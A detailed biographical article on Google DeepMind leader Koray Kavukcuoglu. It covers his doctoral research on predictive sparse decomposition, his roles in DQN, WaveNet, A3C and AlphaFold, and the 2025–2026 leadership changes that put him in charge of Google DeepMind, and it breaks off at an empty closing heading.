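# Koray Kavukcuoglu: education, research and leadership at Google DeepMind

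## From aerospace engineering in Ankara to a doctorate with Yann LeCun

Koray Kavukcuoglu (Kavukçuoğlu in Turkish spelling) is a Turkish computer scientist who leads Google DeepMind, the Google unit that develops the Gemini family of AI models. Google promoted him in August 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*, and he remains the company's Chief AI Architect. Earlier he founded DeepMind's deep learning team. Google's official biography, *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, credits that team with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games, and WaveNet, which generates speech. Before this work, he studied aerospace engineering, worked for a Turkish missile manufacturer and completed a doctorate on how computers can learn to recognise objects in photographs.

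### Education and early jobs

Kavukcuoglu studied aerospace engineering at Middle East Technical University in Ankara, where he received a bachelor's degree in 1999 and a master's in 2003. During those years he also worked as a research and development engineer at Roketsan, a defence company founded in 1988 to lead Turkey's rocket and missile programmes. Demet Cengiz's column *Koray Kavukcuoglu* says he worked there for four years and two months, from 1999 to 2003, while T-VINE's *Turkish AI pioneer Koray Kavukcuoglu takes the helm at Google DeepMind* says around four years.

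IQ.wiki's *Koray Kavukcuoglu* lists him at Roketsan for one year, from September 2001 to September 2002. Two press profiles give four years, which is better supported. Other accounts also contradict IQ.wiki's claims that he has two computer engineering degrees from Boğaziçi University and that he joined DeepMind in 2014. However, the later of the two press profiles may simply repeat earlier coverage.

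He then moved to New York University to study computer science. Cengiz dates his second master's degree to 2003–2005 and his doctorate to 2005–2010. The Computational and Biological Learning Lab (CBLL), where he did his doctoral research, lists him as a master's student from 2005 to 2007 and a doctoral student from 2007 to 2010. The lab had more direct knowledge than Cengiz, a columnist, but its list may count only his years as a member, so he could have begun the master's before 2005. Both sources give 2010 as the year he finished, and his dissertation is dated January 2011. His supervisor was Yann LeCun, who had done much to develop the convolutional neural network, a design that applies the same small filters at every position in an image.

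Cengiz also lists Kavukcuoglu's internships at Siemens in 2007, NEC Laboratories America in 2008 and 2009, and Google in the summer of 2010. After the doctorate he returned to NEC's laboratory in Princeton, New Jersey, as a member of the research staff. According to Aging Analytics' *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, he worked in the machine learning department. In 2012 he left for DeepMind, then an independent British start-up.

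### Hand-made features and scarce labels

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors. In deep learning, the network has many layers, and later layers build on features learned by earlier ones. In supervised learning, every training image comes with a label giving the right answer, such as "aeroplane". Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without such labels.

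When Kavukcuoglu joined LeCun's lab, most vision systems used features designed by engineers rather than learned ones. The best-known design, SIFT, measures the strength of edges in eight directions and adds up the measurements within each of 16 small regions to describe a patch of image with 128 numbers. A separate classifier then learns to use those numbers to distinguish objects. This approach worked well on photographs but rather poorly on other kinds of image. There was also no obvious way to extend it, since nobody knew how to design a second layer of features by hand on top of the first.

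The alternative was to learn features from labelled examples, but these were scarce. Caltech-101, a standard test with about a hundred object categories, allowed 30 training images for each. Unlabelled images were plentiful, so in his dissertation, *Learning Feature Hierarchies for Object Recognition*, Kavukcuoglu (2011) set out to learn features from them first and use labels afterwards.

He started from sparse coding, an established method that describes an input as a combination of a few elements from a learned dictionary. For images, the dictionary is a set of small patterns that outnumber the pixels in an image patch. Many combinations can therefore rebuild the same patch, and the method selects one that uses few patterns. After training on photographs, the patterns are short edges at various positions, angles and scales, much like those that cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals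 respond to.

Sparse coding had two drawbacks for recognition. A computer had to run an iterative search for the best combination of patterns for every new patch, which was too slow for large collections or live video. A slight change in the image could also produce a quite different set of patterns.

### Predictive sparse decomposition

The remedy came in a technical report from the lab. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, trained a small, fast function alongside the dictionary to predict what the slow search would find. They named the method predictive sparse decomposition, or PSD. In the dissertation's notation, it minimises this quantity:

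E = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + α‖z − F(x)‖²

Here x is the image patch, as a list of pixel values. D is the dictionary, with one pattern in each column, and z is the code, which lists how much of each pattern to combine. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and the version rebuilt from the code. The second term, weighted by λ, adds up the absolute values of the code's entries and so penalises codes that use many patterns or large amounts. The third, weighted by α, measures the gap between the code and the output of the predictor F. The predictor is a single neural network layer that multiplies the patch by a set of filters, uses the tanh function to map each result into the range from −1 to 1, and rescales it.

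As a small example of the three terms, suppose a "patch" has two pixels, x = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three patterns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). λ and α are both 1, and the predictor's output is (0, 0, 5.5). The code (3, 4, 0) rebuilds the patch perfectly, but its sparsity term is 7 and its prediction term is 55.25, for a total of 62.25. The code (0, 0, 5) also rebuilds the patch perfectly, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and its total is 5 + 0.25 = 5.25, the lowest possible for any code.

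Without the third term, the best code would be (0, 0, 4), which has a small reconstruction error but a smaller penalty. The prediction of 5.5 raises the last entry to 5. Training then lowers the prediction from 5.5 towards 5. If the dictionary stays fixed and training repeats the same patch, the code and the prediction both fall until they reach 4. The predictor then gives in one step the answer that used to need a search.

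Real training alternates in the same way over thousands of patches. For each patch, the algorithm holds the dictionary and the predictor fixed and searches for the best code, starting from the predictor's output. Then it holds the code fixed and adjusts the dictionary and the predictor by one small step. It also rescales every pattern to length one, because otherwise it could lower the sparsity penalty just by shrinking the codes and enlarging the patterns. After training, recognition needs only the predictor.

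Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found the predictor more than 100 times faster than feature-sign search, an exact sparse coding algorithm, and more than 800 times faster at the setting that gave the best accuracy. On Caltech-101, a simple system with 64 PSD filters recognised 53% of the test images. The 2008 report describes the predictor's recognition as "even better" than that of the exact codes. Kavukcuoglu changed this to "even slightly better" in his dissertation, a fair correction because differences under one percentage point were not statistically significant.

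The predictor only roughly approximated the exact codes. Its signal-to-noise ratio against them was 3.1 decibels, so the error had about half the variance of the signal. On handwritten digits, PSD reconstructed the images less accurately than any rival method in the comparison but still gave the best recognition results.

The stability of the predictor's codes may explain part of this, since a rough code that stays the same is more useful to a classifier than a precise one that keeps changing. In a test on 400 video frames, a code entry that was positive in one frame was still positive in the next 59% of the time with the exact algorithm and 95% of the time with the predictor. The exact algorithm's figure was no better than PSD's for randomly chosen pairs of frames.

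A 2009 follow-up with Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, Rob Fergus and LeCun applied the sparsity penalty to overlapping groups of patterns instead of single ones. This made neighbouring patterns similar, so their pooled response barely changed when the image shifted or rotated slightly. On Caltech-101, the learned features performed about as well as SIFT (65.5% accuracy against a published 64.6%). On handwritten digits, which SIFT was not designed for, they had an error rate of 1.0%, compared with 1.5% for SIFT.

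### Random filters against learned ones

PSD yields one layer of features. To build a deeper system, Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues Kevin Jarrett, Ranzato and LeCun stacked two stages, each with the same sequence of operations. First, a bank of filters slides over the image. Rectification then replaces each response by its absolute value. Next, contrast normalisation subtracts the local average and divides by the local variation. Finally, pooling averages neighbouring responses so that small shifts matter less. The second stage applies 4,096 filters of its own to the first stage's output.

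They then tested how much each ingredient contributed. They set the filters either at random or by PSD, then either left them fixed or fine-tuned them through supervised training of the whole system. The table gives the accuracy of the two-stage systems on Caltech-101, in per cent, as Kavukcuoglu reported it.

| Filters | Rectification, normalisation and pooling | Rectification and pooling | Pooling only |
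|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.9 | 33.7 | 8.8 |
| PSD | 63.7 | 46.7 | 9.1 |
| Random, then fine-tuned | 64.7 | 59.5 | 29.7 |
| PSD, then fine-tuned | 65.5 | 60.5 | 32.0 |

In the first column, untrained random filters scored within a point of the PSD filters, and the margin of error was about a point. Kavukcuoglu called this the "most astonishing result" of the set, and it is an awkward one for a dissertation about unsupervised learning. PSD had a clear advantage, of 13 points, only when contrast normalisation was missing and the filters were not fine-tuned. The choice of operations between the filters mattered far more than how the filters were learned. Without rectification, positive and negative responses cancel out when the pooling step averages them, and accuracy falls sharply.

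Caltech-101 has only 30 images per category, which makes methods that learn little look better than they are. So the group repeated the comparison on NORB, a set of 24,300 labelled training pictures of objects in five categories, seen from many angles. Random filters did well with few labels but fell behind as the number of labels grew. Filters learned from labels alone did better than filters learned through PSD alone. With all the labels, fine-tuned systems had an error rate of 5.6% when they started from random filters and 5.5% when they started from PSD filters. Unsupervised training helped most with fewer than about 100 labelled examples per category, and its benefit faded above that.

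### Whole images and pedestrians

Training on separate patches gave PSD another weakness. An edge can fall anywhere in a patch, so the dictionary fills up with copies of the same edge in slightly different places. Most of those copies are redundant when the filters later slide across a whole image. In a 2010 paper with Pierre Sermanet, Y-Lan Boureau, Karol Gregor, Michaël Mathieu and LeCun, Kavukcuoglu applied sparse coding to the entire image at once. Each pattern can then appear at any position, so the dictionary needs to hold it only once. This left room for a wider range of angles and for new shapes such as corners and spots.

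On Caltech-101, a single stage of such filters reached 57.1% accuracy without fine-tuning, compared with 52.2% for the patch-based version. With two stages the gain was smaller (65.3% against 63.7%), and after fine-tuning it was within the margin of error. Kavukcuoglu's plausible explanation is that supervised training also works on whole images, so it removes some of the redundancy itself.

The most practical test was pedestrian detection on the INRIA dataset, which has 2,416 pictures of people for training (half of them mirror images) and 1,218 photographs without people. Detectors were compared by the share of pedestrians they missed at an average of one false alarm per image. The two-stage network missed 14.8% when training started from random weights and 11.5% when it started from weights learned by unsupervised training. Histograms of gradients, a widely used hand-designed method, missed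 23.1%, and the best published system missed 8.7%. Kavukcuoglu pointed out that his network used only small grey images at a nearly fixed scale, while the leading systems used colour and several resolutions.

It is the dissertation's clearest success for unsupervised training, though it rests on a comparison of one pair of systems and has no error bars. Retraining on false alarms improved the result more. After the first round of training, the group added the detector's worst false alarms to the training set as negative examples and trained again. Four rounds of this reduced the miss rate from 23.6% to 11.5%.

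### His own share of the work

Most of this research appeared in four joint papers. Kavukcuoglu is the first author of three and the second, after Jarrett, of the one on multi-stage systems. Author order is weak evidence of who had which idea, so the dissertation, which he wrote alone, is more informative. In its conclusion he traces the general scheme, a fast predictor paired with a dictionary, to a 2006 paper by Ranzato and others in LeCun's lab, and then explains what PSD changed. It used a simpler sparsity penalty and dropped an intermediate version's requirement that the predictor and dictionary mirror each other, which left researchers free to try other kinds of predictor. PSD was therefore a well-chosen improvement to an existing line of work, and he presents it that way.

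He writes "we" throughout, so it is unclear who did what in each paper. The sixth chapter is probably closest to solo work, since it cites no earlier paper of his as its basis. There he replaces the single best code with an average over many plausible ones, and finds that the averaged codes change less from one video frame to the next. He leaves open whether this improves recognition.

His acknowledgements also thank Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, who had worked at NEC on neural networks for language, for the chance to work with them. The three co-wrote a 2009 paper with three others on using unlabelled data to help label sequences. *Publications of Koray Kavukcuoglu*, a list kept by the Swiss research institute Idiap, adds two better-known titles from 2011. "Natural Language Processing (Almost) from Scratch" did for text roughly what the dissertation tried to do for images. Its network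 learned features of words from mostly unlabelled text, whereas earlier systems relied on features that experts designed for each task. The other title is about Torch7, a software environment for machine learning that the widely used PyTorch later grew out of.

### What overtook the method and what lasted

LeCun's lab, CBLL, got better results on Caltech-101 by combining learning with hand-designed features than by learning all the features. Its project page *Learning Feature Hierarchies for Object Recognition*, which has the same title as the dissertation, reports just over 70% for a convolutional network trained first with sparse coding and then with supervision. A system that applied sparse coding to hand-designed SIFT features passed 75%.

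Larger sets of labelled images then became available. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet recognition contest with a deep convolutional network trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, from random starting weights and with no unsupervised stage. The NORB results were early evidence that unsupervised training gives almost no benefit when there are enough labels. Over the following years, computer vision researchers largely gave up layer-by-layer unsupervised training, and PSD is no longer used to build recognition systems.

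Some ideas from this work remained in use. Rectification became a standard component of deep networks, usually in a form that sets negative values to zero. Kavukcuoglu had also tried that form and found that it worked about as well as the absolute value. The idea of training a network to imitate a slow optimisation also spread. *Fast approximations to structured sparse coding and applications to object classification* (2012) cites the PSD report and addresses the same problem for more elaborate kinds of sparse code. If α in the PSD formula grows without limit, the code and the prediction become identical, and the result is a sparse autoencoder, a network that computes a sparse code for its input and rebuilds the input from that code. Researchers now use networks of this general kind to study the internal workings of language models.

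Kavukcuoglu also returned to learning from unlabelled images, using different methods. His page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists him as one of 14 authors on "Bootstrap Your Own Latent", a 2020 paper on self-supervised learning, in which a network takes its training targets from the data instead of from human labels.

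## His research at DeepMind and the honours it brought

Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind in 2012, according to most accounts. In August 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Kavukcuoglu had been at the lab for 13 years, which implies he joined in 2013. He was there by December 2013, when the first DQN paper listed him with a DeepMind address. According to Aging Analytics, he worked as a research scientist and led the deep learning team.

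In its first well-known result, the team combined neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by trial and error from rewards. Video game scores served as the rewards, so the system did not need labelled data, the shortage of which had shaped Kavukcuoglu's doctoral work.

### Learning from the score

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented DQN, a network that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s. The network received the screen image, changes in the score, a signal when a game ended and the list of possible joystick moves. It had no information about the rules or what the shapes on the screen were.

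In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and repeats from the new state. Here the reward is the change in score, which is much less informative than a label because points can arrive thousands of steps after the move that earned them.

DQN estimates a Q-value for every possible action, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a future reward by a discount factor, γ, slightly below 1. In a Pong game that DeepMind analysed, all the actions had values of about 0.7 while the ball was still approaching. A moment later the value of "up" was still high, but "down" had fallen to −0.9 because moving down would have lost the ball and a point.

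Nobody knows the true Q-values in advance, so DQN builds its own training target, y, from the next step of play:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the last term is the network's highest Q-value estimate for any action a′ in that state. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.99 and the best next value is 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network had predicted 5.5 for the action it took, its prediction was 0.45 too low, and training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the square of that error. When a game ends there is no next state, so the target is the reward alone. Over many updates, the Q-value estimates for earlier moves come to reflect the rewards those moves led to.

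The agent must also try moves that look bad, or it could not correct its wrong estimates. DQN started with entirely random moves and reduced them to one in ten over the first million frames.

The network took the last four frames as input because a single frame would not show which way a ball was moving. Each frame was reduced to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels. Two convolutional layers and a layer of 256 units processed this input, and the output layer gave the Q-values of all the actions at once.

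The design's one clear link to Kavukcuoglu's doctorate was the rectification in its layers, for which the paper cites his earlier study with Jarrett, Ranzato and LeCun. But it had no unsupervised stage. Martin Riedmiller, another DQN author, had worked on a system that first compressed images with an unsupervised network and then applied reinforcement learning to the result. DQN learned its features from the rewards alone, and its designers argued that such features might be more relevant to choosing actions.

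### Keeping the training stable

Combining neural networks with reinforcement learning was an old idea with a poor reputation. In the early 1990s, the program TD-Gammon had used this combination to learn backgammon at a superhuman level, but attempts to repeat the success in chess, Go and draughts went less well. Researchers also showed that Q-learning, the method behind DQN's target, could diverge when a neural network supplied the estimates, meaning the estimates might never settle.

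Learning is difficult partly because consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network trained on them in order gets the same situation over and over. The agent's behaviour also determines the data it learns from. If its current estimates favour moving left, most of its new experience comes from the left of the screen, and a small change in those estimates can suddenly shift that experience to the right.

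Experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin had described 20 years earlier, helps with both. The agent stores each step (the state, action, reward and next state) in a memory that covers the most recent million frames. For every update it draws 32 stored steps at random, so they come from many situations and many stages of its learning. It can also learn from the same step more than once. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN's performance deteriorated severely without replay.

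A longer paper, published in *Nature* in February 2015, added a target network. In the example above, the same network produces both the prediction of 5.5 and the value of 5 used in the target. Because two consecutive screens look alike, raising the prediction tends to raise the next state's value too. If that value rises from 5 to 5.4, the target moves from 5.95 to about 6.35, and the prediction has to rise further to match it. The 2015 version therefore calculated its targets with an older copy of the network, which was updated only at intervals. Between updates, the target for this step stays at 5.95.

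### Results on Atari games

The 2013 test used the same network design and settings for all seven games, except that DQN chose a new action on every third frame in Space Invaders instead of every fourth. The four-frame interval made the game's blinking lasers invisible.

The table compares DQN's average scores with those of random play, the better of two earlier learning methods that used hand-designed features, and an expert human player who had spent about two hours on each game.

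| Game | Random play | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the human expert at Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Mnih and colleagues described its Beam Rider result as "close to human performance", which was generous because it scored only a little over half as much as the expert. In the remaining three games, its improvement over random play was only 6% to 11% of the expert's.

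The paper's explanation is that these three games need long-term strategies. Discounting makes such strategies harder to learn, because at 0.99 per step, a reward 100 decisions away (less than seven seconds of play) counts for about 37% of its value. The researchers had also set every gain in score to 1 and every loss to −1 during training, so that the same settings would work across games. They acknowledged that this left the agent unable to tell a large reward from a small one.

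An evolutionary method did better than DQN at Space Invaders, scoring 1,720 points in its best game, while DQN's best was 1,075. It relied on a hand-made object detector and a fixed sequence of moves that happened to work, so it would probably have failed if the game had varied. Even so, the paper claimed the best results on only six of the seven games.

The 2015 paper extended the test to 49 games. DQN outperformed earlier learning methods on 43 of them, and in more than half it scored over 75% on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. After 600 training games of Breakout, it had found the best strategy, which is to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it. It learned slowly by human standards, needing about 38 days' worth of play for each game.

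The abstract described this level as comparable to the professional tester's, and the title used the phrase "human-level". DQN's results were more modest on a stricter test. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) compared methods on 57 games that started from positions taken from human play. DQN's mean score was 121.9% of the human level, but its median was 47.5%. Very high scores in some games raised the mean, while in half of the games DQN scored below half the human level.

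### What replaced DQN

Other DeepMind researchers soon improved the method. DQN's target uses the highest of several estimates, so it favours those that are too high by chance. If two actions are both worth 5 and the network estimates them at 4.5 and 5.5, the target uses 5.5. Double DQN reduced this bias by choosing the next action with one network and valuing it with another, and it scored a median of 110.9% on the stricter test. A version that replayed the most instructive steps more often, an idea similar to one suggested in the 2013 paper, reached 127.6%.

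Kavukcuoglu was also an author of the 2016 paper on A3C, a method that runs many copies of a game in parallel, each at a different point, so that the shared network gets varied data without a replay memory. Its mean score was 623.0%, the highest in the comparison, and its median was 112.6%. Training took four days on 16 ordinary processor cores, compared with eight days on a graphics processor for the DQN variants. PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017, later became more common than A3C among methods that learn a policy directly.

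A few Atari games remained difficult for years. In Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, dates success across the set of 57 games to 2020. DeepMind's Agent57 achieved this, using an additional controller to adjust how it explored each game. DQN now serves mainly as a teaching example and a baseline for comparison, though the textbook treats its ability to choose actions directly from pixels as a major achievement.

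### WaveNet and synthetic speech

Kavukcuoglu also co-authored *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman et al., 2016), a very different kind of work that dealt with speech synthesis. Speech synthesisers at the time either stitched together fragments of recorded speech or used a statistical model to control an artificial voice. *WaveNet* instead trained a network to produce the sound wave directly, one sample at a time, at 16,000 samples per second of audio.

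WaveNet treats the probability of a whole recording as a product of smaller predictions:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one sample given all the earlier ones. To generate speech, the program picks a value according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the recording and predicts the next sample. Digital audio usually allows 65,536 values per sample, too many to predict conveniently, so the researchers reduced them to 256. Their scale has finer steps for quiet sounds, so a sample at 1% of the maximum amplitude is placed 23% of the way from zero to the maximum.

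The network has to take in a long stretch of earlier sound without becoming very large. It uses causal convolutions, which are filters that use only present and past values. A filter of width 2 combines two neighbouring values, so ten ordinary layers of such filters would cover just 11 samples.

WaveNet instead spaces out the two inputs. They are 1 step apart in the first layer, and this gap, called the dilation, doubles with each layer until it reaches 512 in the tenth. Each layer adds its dilation to the number of samples the network covers, so ten layers cover 1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds at 16,000 samples a second. Repeating the block of ten layers increases the coverage further.

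Without text to read, WaveNet produced smooth, human-sounding speech in made-up words and imitated the speakers' breathing. A single network learned the voices of 109 people, and adding speakers improved its predictions.

For text-to-speech, the researchers used 24.6 hours of English and 34.8 hours of Mandarin, each from a professional speaker. Listeners rated how natural the results sounded, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

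| Speech | US English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Stitched recordings | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Human recording | 4.55 | 4.21 |

In English, WaveNet halved the gap between the best earlier system and a human recording, from 0.69 to 0.34 points. In Mandarin it closed 69% of the gap, and the margins of error for WaveNet and the human voice overlapped. Van den Oord and colleagues trained all the systems on the same recordings, so the comparison was fair.

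However, WaveNet relied on other software to turn text into linguistic features, and on separate models to supply the length of each sound and the pitch of the voice. Without the pitch information it sometimes stressed the wrong words, probably because it took only 240 milliseconds of audio into account at a time, which was too short to capture the intonation of a sentence.

WaveNet was also too slow for a product. It could process all the samples of a recording in parallel during training, but it had to generate new audio one sample at a time. In 2017 DeepMind solved this with a second network that learned to imitate a trained WaveNet and produce all the samples at once. Kavukcuoglu's doctoral work had used a similar approach, training a fast predictor to imitate a slow search. The new version was about 1,000 times faster, and Google introduced it in October 2017 as the voice of Google Assistant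 in US English and Japanese. In 2018 Google began selling WaveNet voices to other companies through its cloud service.

Later systems handled the parts that WaveNet had left to other software. Google's Tacotron 2, also from 2017, learned to turn text into a spectrogram (a map of sound frequencies over time), which a modified WaveNet then converted to audio. Many newer systems generate compressed audio codes instead of working sample by sample.

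### What the author lists prove

When DeepMind (2019) presented its leadership team, it called Kavukcuoglu "a key contributor" to many of its breakthroughs. An employer's praise for its own vice-president is weak evidence, but the papers give more detail about his role. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it. Some papers also list each author's contributions, which is better evidence than author order.

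Kavukcuoglu's contribution is best documented for DQN. He was second of seven authors on the 2013 paper and second of 19 on the 2015 paper, after Volodymyr Mnih both times. The 2015 paper's contribution statement lists him among the people who conceived the problem and technical framework, developed and tested the algorithms, managed the project and wrote the text. No other author appears under all four headings. He was therefore one of DQN's main creators as well as one of its managers, though Mnih has the better claim to be its lead researcher.

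He was the last of nine authors on WaveNet, after first author Aäron van den Oord, and the last of eight on A3C, after first author Mnih. Being listed last fits the head of a research team and suggests that he supervised the work, but it does not show how much of either design came from him.

The case for crediting Kavukcuoglu with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is weaker. AlphaGo used one kind of neural network to evaluate positions and another to select moves. He is 18th of 20 authors on *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), just before Thore Graepel and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. That position may indicate a senior role, but it does not support calling AlphaGo his project.

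The author list of the 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, gives an incomplete picture of Kavukcuoglu's role. He is third from last of 34 authors and is not among the 19 credited with equal contributions, but the paper's contribution statement lists him with Hassabis, Richard Evans and Andrew Senior as the four people who conceived the AlphaFold project. It also credits him with technical advice and with helping to manage the research. It does not list him among those who developed the network or conceived its end-to-end approach, and it names John Jumper and Hassabis as the leaders of the research.

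Press profiles have nevertheless linked him to "Nobel-winning projects". Of the systems described here, only AlphaFold is connected with a Nobel Prize. Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the 2024 chemistry prize for protein structure prediction, and David Baker of the University of Washington received the other half for designing new proteins. Kavukcuoglu helped to start the AlphaFold work, but he is not a laureate.

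### Fellowship and citations

In 2022 Kavukcuoglu became one of 72 new fellows of the Royal Academy of Engineering, the United Kingdom's national engineering academy (Royal Academy of Engineering, 2022). Its profile, *Koray Kavukcuoglu FREng*, cites his "contribution and leadership" in AI. The fields it lists include unsupervised learning, the subject of his doctorate, as well as deep reinforcement learning and generative models, which include DQN and WaveNet respectively. It also mentions his part in the research community's ethical discussions and the "managerial skills needed to run a large and very successful research organisation".

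The same profile, which describes him as DeepMind's vice-president of research and technology, credits him with more than 100,000 citations as of about 2022. The figure shows that other researchers made heavy use of his papers, but it is a poor measure of his own contribution to them. Citation counts normally give every author full credit, so a citation of the AlphaFold 2 paper adds as much to his total as to Jumper's.

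## From research director to head of Google DeepMind

Kavukcuoglu was DeepMind's director of research, then vice-president of research, then vice-president of research and technology, and later chief technology officer. It is not certain when he became director of research. For the next three posts, official pages and announcements show dates when he already held each job, but not when he started.

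| Post | Date |
|---|---|
| Director of research, DeepMind | No firm date |
| Vice-president of research, DeepMind | A vice-president by 2019 |
| Vice-president of research and technology, DeepMind | Held in 2022 |
| Chief technology officer, Google DeepMind | By December 2024 |
| Chief AI Architect and senior vice-president, Google | June 2025 |
| Senior vice-president, Google DeepMind | August 2026 |

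The December 2024 date comes from Google's announcement of Gemini 2.0, which he signed with Hassabis as chief technology officer.

### The 2023 merger and Gemini

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $500 million to $650 million, and Hassabis continued to run it from London. Google had a second AI lab, Google Brain, which the engineer Jeff Dean had co-founded in the United States in 2011. The two labs worked separately until OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT surprised Google in late 2022.

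In April 2023 Pichai merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive and Dean as chief scientist. Hassabis argued that building more capable AI safely required "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and simpler decision-making, according to a statement quoted in ITPro's *Demis Hassabis*. The new unit's main task was Gemini. In October 2024 the Gemini app team joined Google DeepMind too, according to Google's *The AI opportunity*, so the same organisation now built both the models and the app.

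Accounts of Kavukcuoglu's role in Gemini differ. According to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* (2026), he is the only Gemini co-lead still at Google. However, Cai's August 2026 Reuters report, *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, names the co-leads as Dean, Oriol Vinyals and Noam Shazeer. The accounts may describe different levels of management. Dean and Vinyals were the original technical leads, while Kavukcuoglu was an executive responsible for model development as a whole.

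It is also unclear when he took on that responsibility. In a second Reuters report, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Cai cites two people who said Hassabis handed management of Gemini to his deputies shortly after getting it started in 2023. Five people said Kavukcuoglu had taken over model development more than a year before August 2026, which would be by the summer of 2025.

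### Chief AI Architect

On 11 June 2025 Pichai announced in a memo to company leaders that Kavukcuoglu would take a new post, Chief AI Architect. The news site Semafor, which broke the story, reported that Pichai wanted him to "accelerate how we bring our world-leading models into our products" (Albergotti, 2025, *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*). The memo's goals were closer integration of models and products, faster iteration and greater efficiency.

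Google's models were improving faster than its products. Many people in the industry then considered Gemini the best family of models, but Google had built few popular new products with it. One exception was NotebookLM, which can turn a user's documents into a podcast-like conversation. Kavukcuoglu had already spent some months working with product leaders and briefing them on what future models would probably be able to do, so that they could plan ahead. The new post made this work official. Babu and Cai noted in Reuters that investors also wanted returns on Alphabet's AI-related capital spending, which the company expected to reach $75 billion that year.

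After taking the post, Kavukcuoglu reported to Pichai as Chief AI Architect and a senior vice-president of Google, and still reported to Hassabis as the lab's chief technology officer. He also moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

The launch of Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 illustrates what the job involved. Google released the model in the Gemini app, to developers and in its search engine on the same day, the first time a version of Gemini had been in search from launch. Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis jointly signed the technical part of the announcement. Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that it pushed OpenAI to declare a "code red", as Google had done after ChatGPT's release.

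Pichai had asked for this kind of simultaneous launch in his memo, so it is reasonable to give Kavukcuoglu some credit for it. It is harder to credit him with the quality of the model, since Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer were leading its development.

His influence went well beyond getting models into products. Four people told Reuters that in the months after the appointment he became the central figure shaping Gemini's direction, while some other DeepMind leaders lost influence. One of them said Kavukcuoglu had the backing of Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who holds no executive title but has been informally involved in training the models. Even before the move to California, Kavukcuoglu rather than Hassabis had been the lab's main contact with Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses.

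### The handover of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google published two messages to staff, from Pichai and Hassabis, under the heading *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice-president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai, and remained Chief AI Architect. Google's *Featured authors* page lists him with both titles. Neither he nor anyone else received the title of chief executive, which Hassabis had held.

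Pichai gave him responsibility for:

- the development of Gemini models
- frontier AI research
- the Gemini app and developer teams

Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. He also advises Kavukcuoglu and the lab's other leaders and works with Pichai on AGI strategy. He wrote that he was giving up "day-to-day operational responsibilities" because he felt AGI was close and wanted time for the larger questions it raised. An Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that he would have few direct reports.

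These messages left some doubt about who would decide if the chair and the senior vice-president disagreed. A Google spokesperson settled this, at least formally, by telling Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind.

Kavukcuoglu sent staff a memo of his own, which Axios quotes in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. He wrote that the lab's mission had not changed, that his main concern was a clear path to delivering the planned Gemini models, and that the lab "must operate with absolute intention and velocity".

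Dean left Google on the same day to found a company, Discovery Loop, with Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. A Google spokesperson said the two announcements were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Alphabet's shares fell by about 4% after the announcements.

### Formality, loss of independence or power struggle

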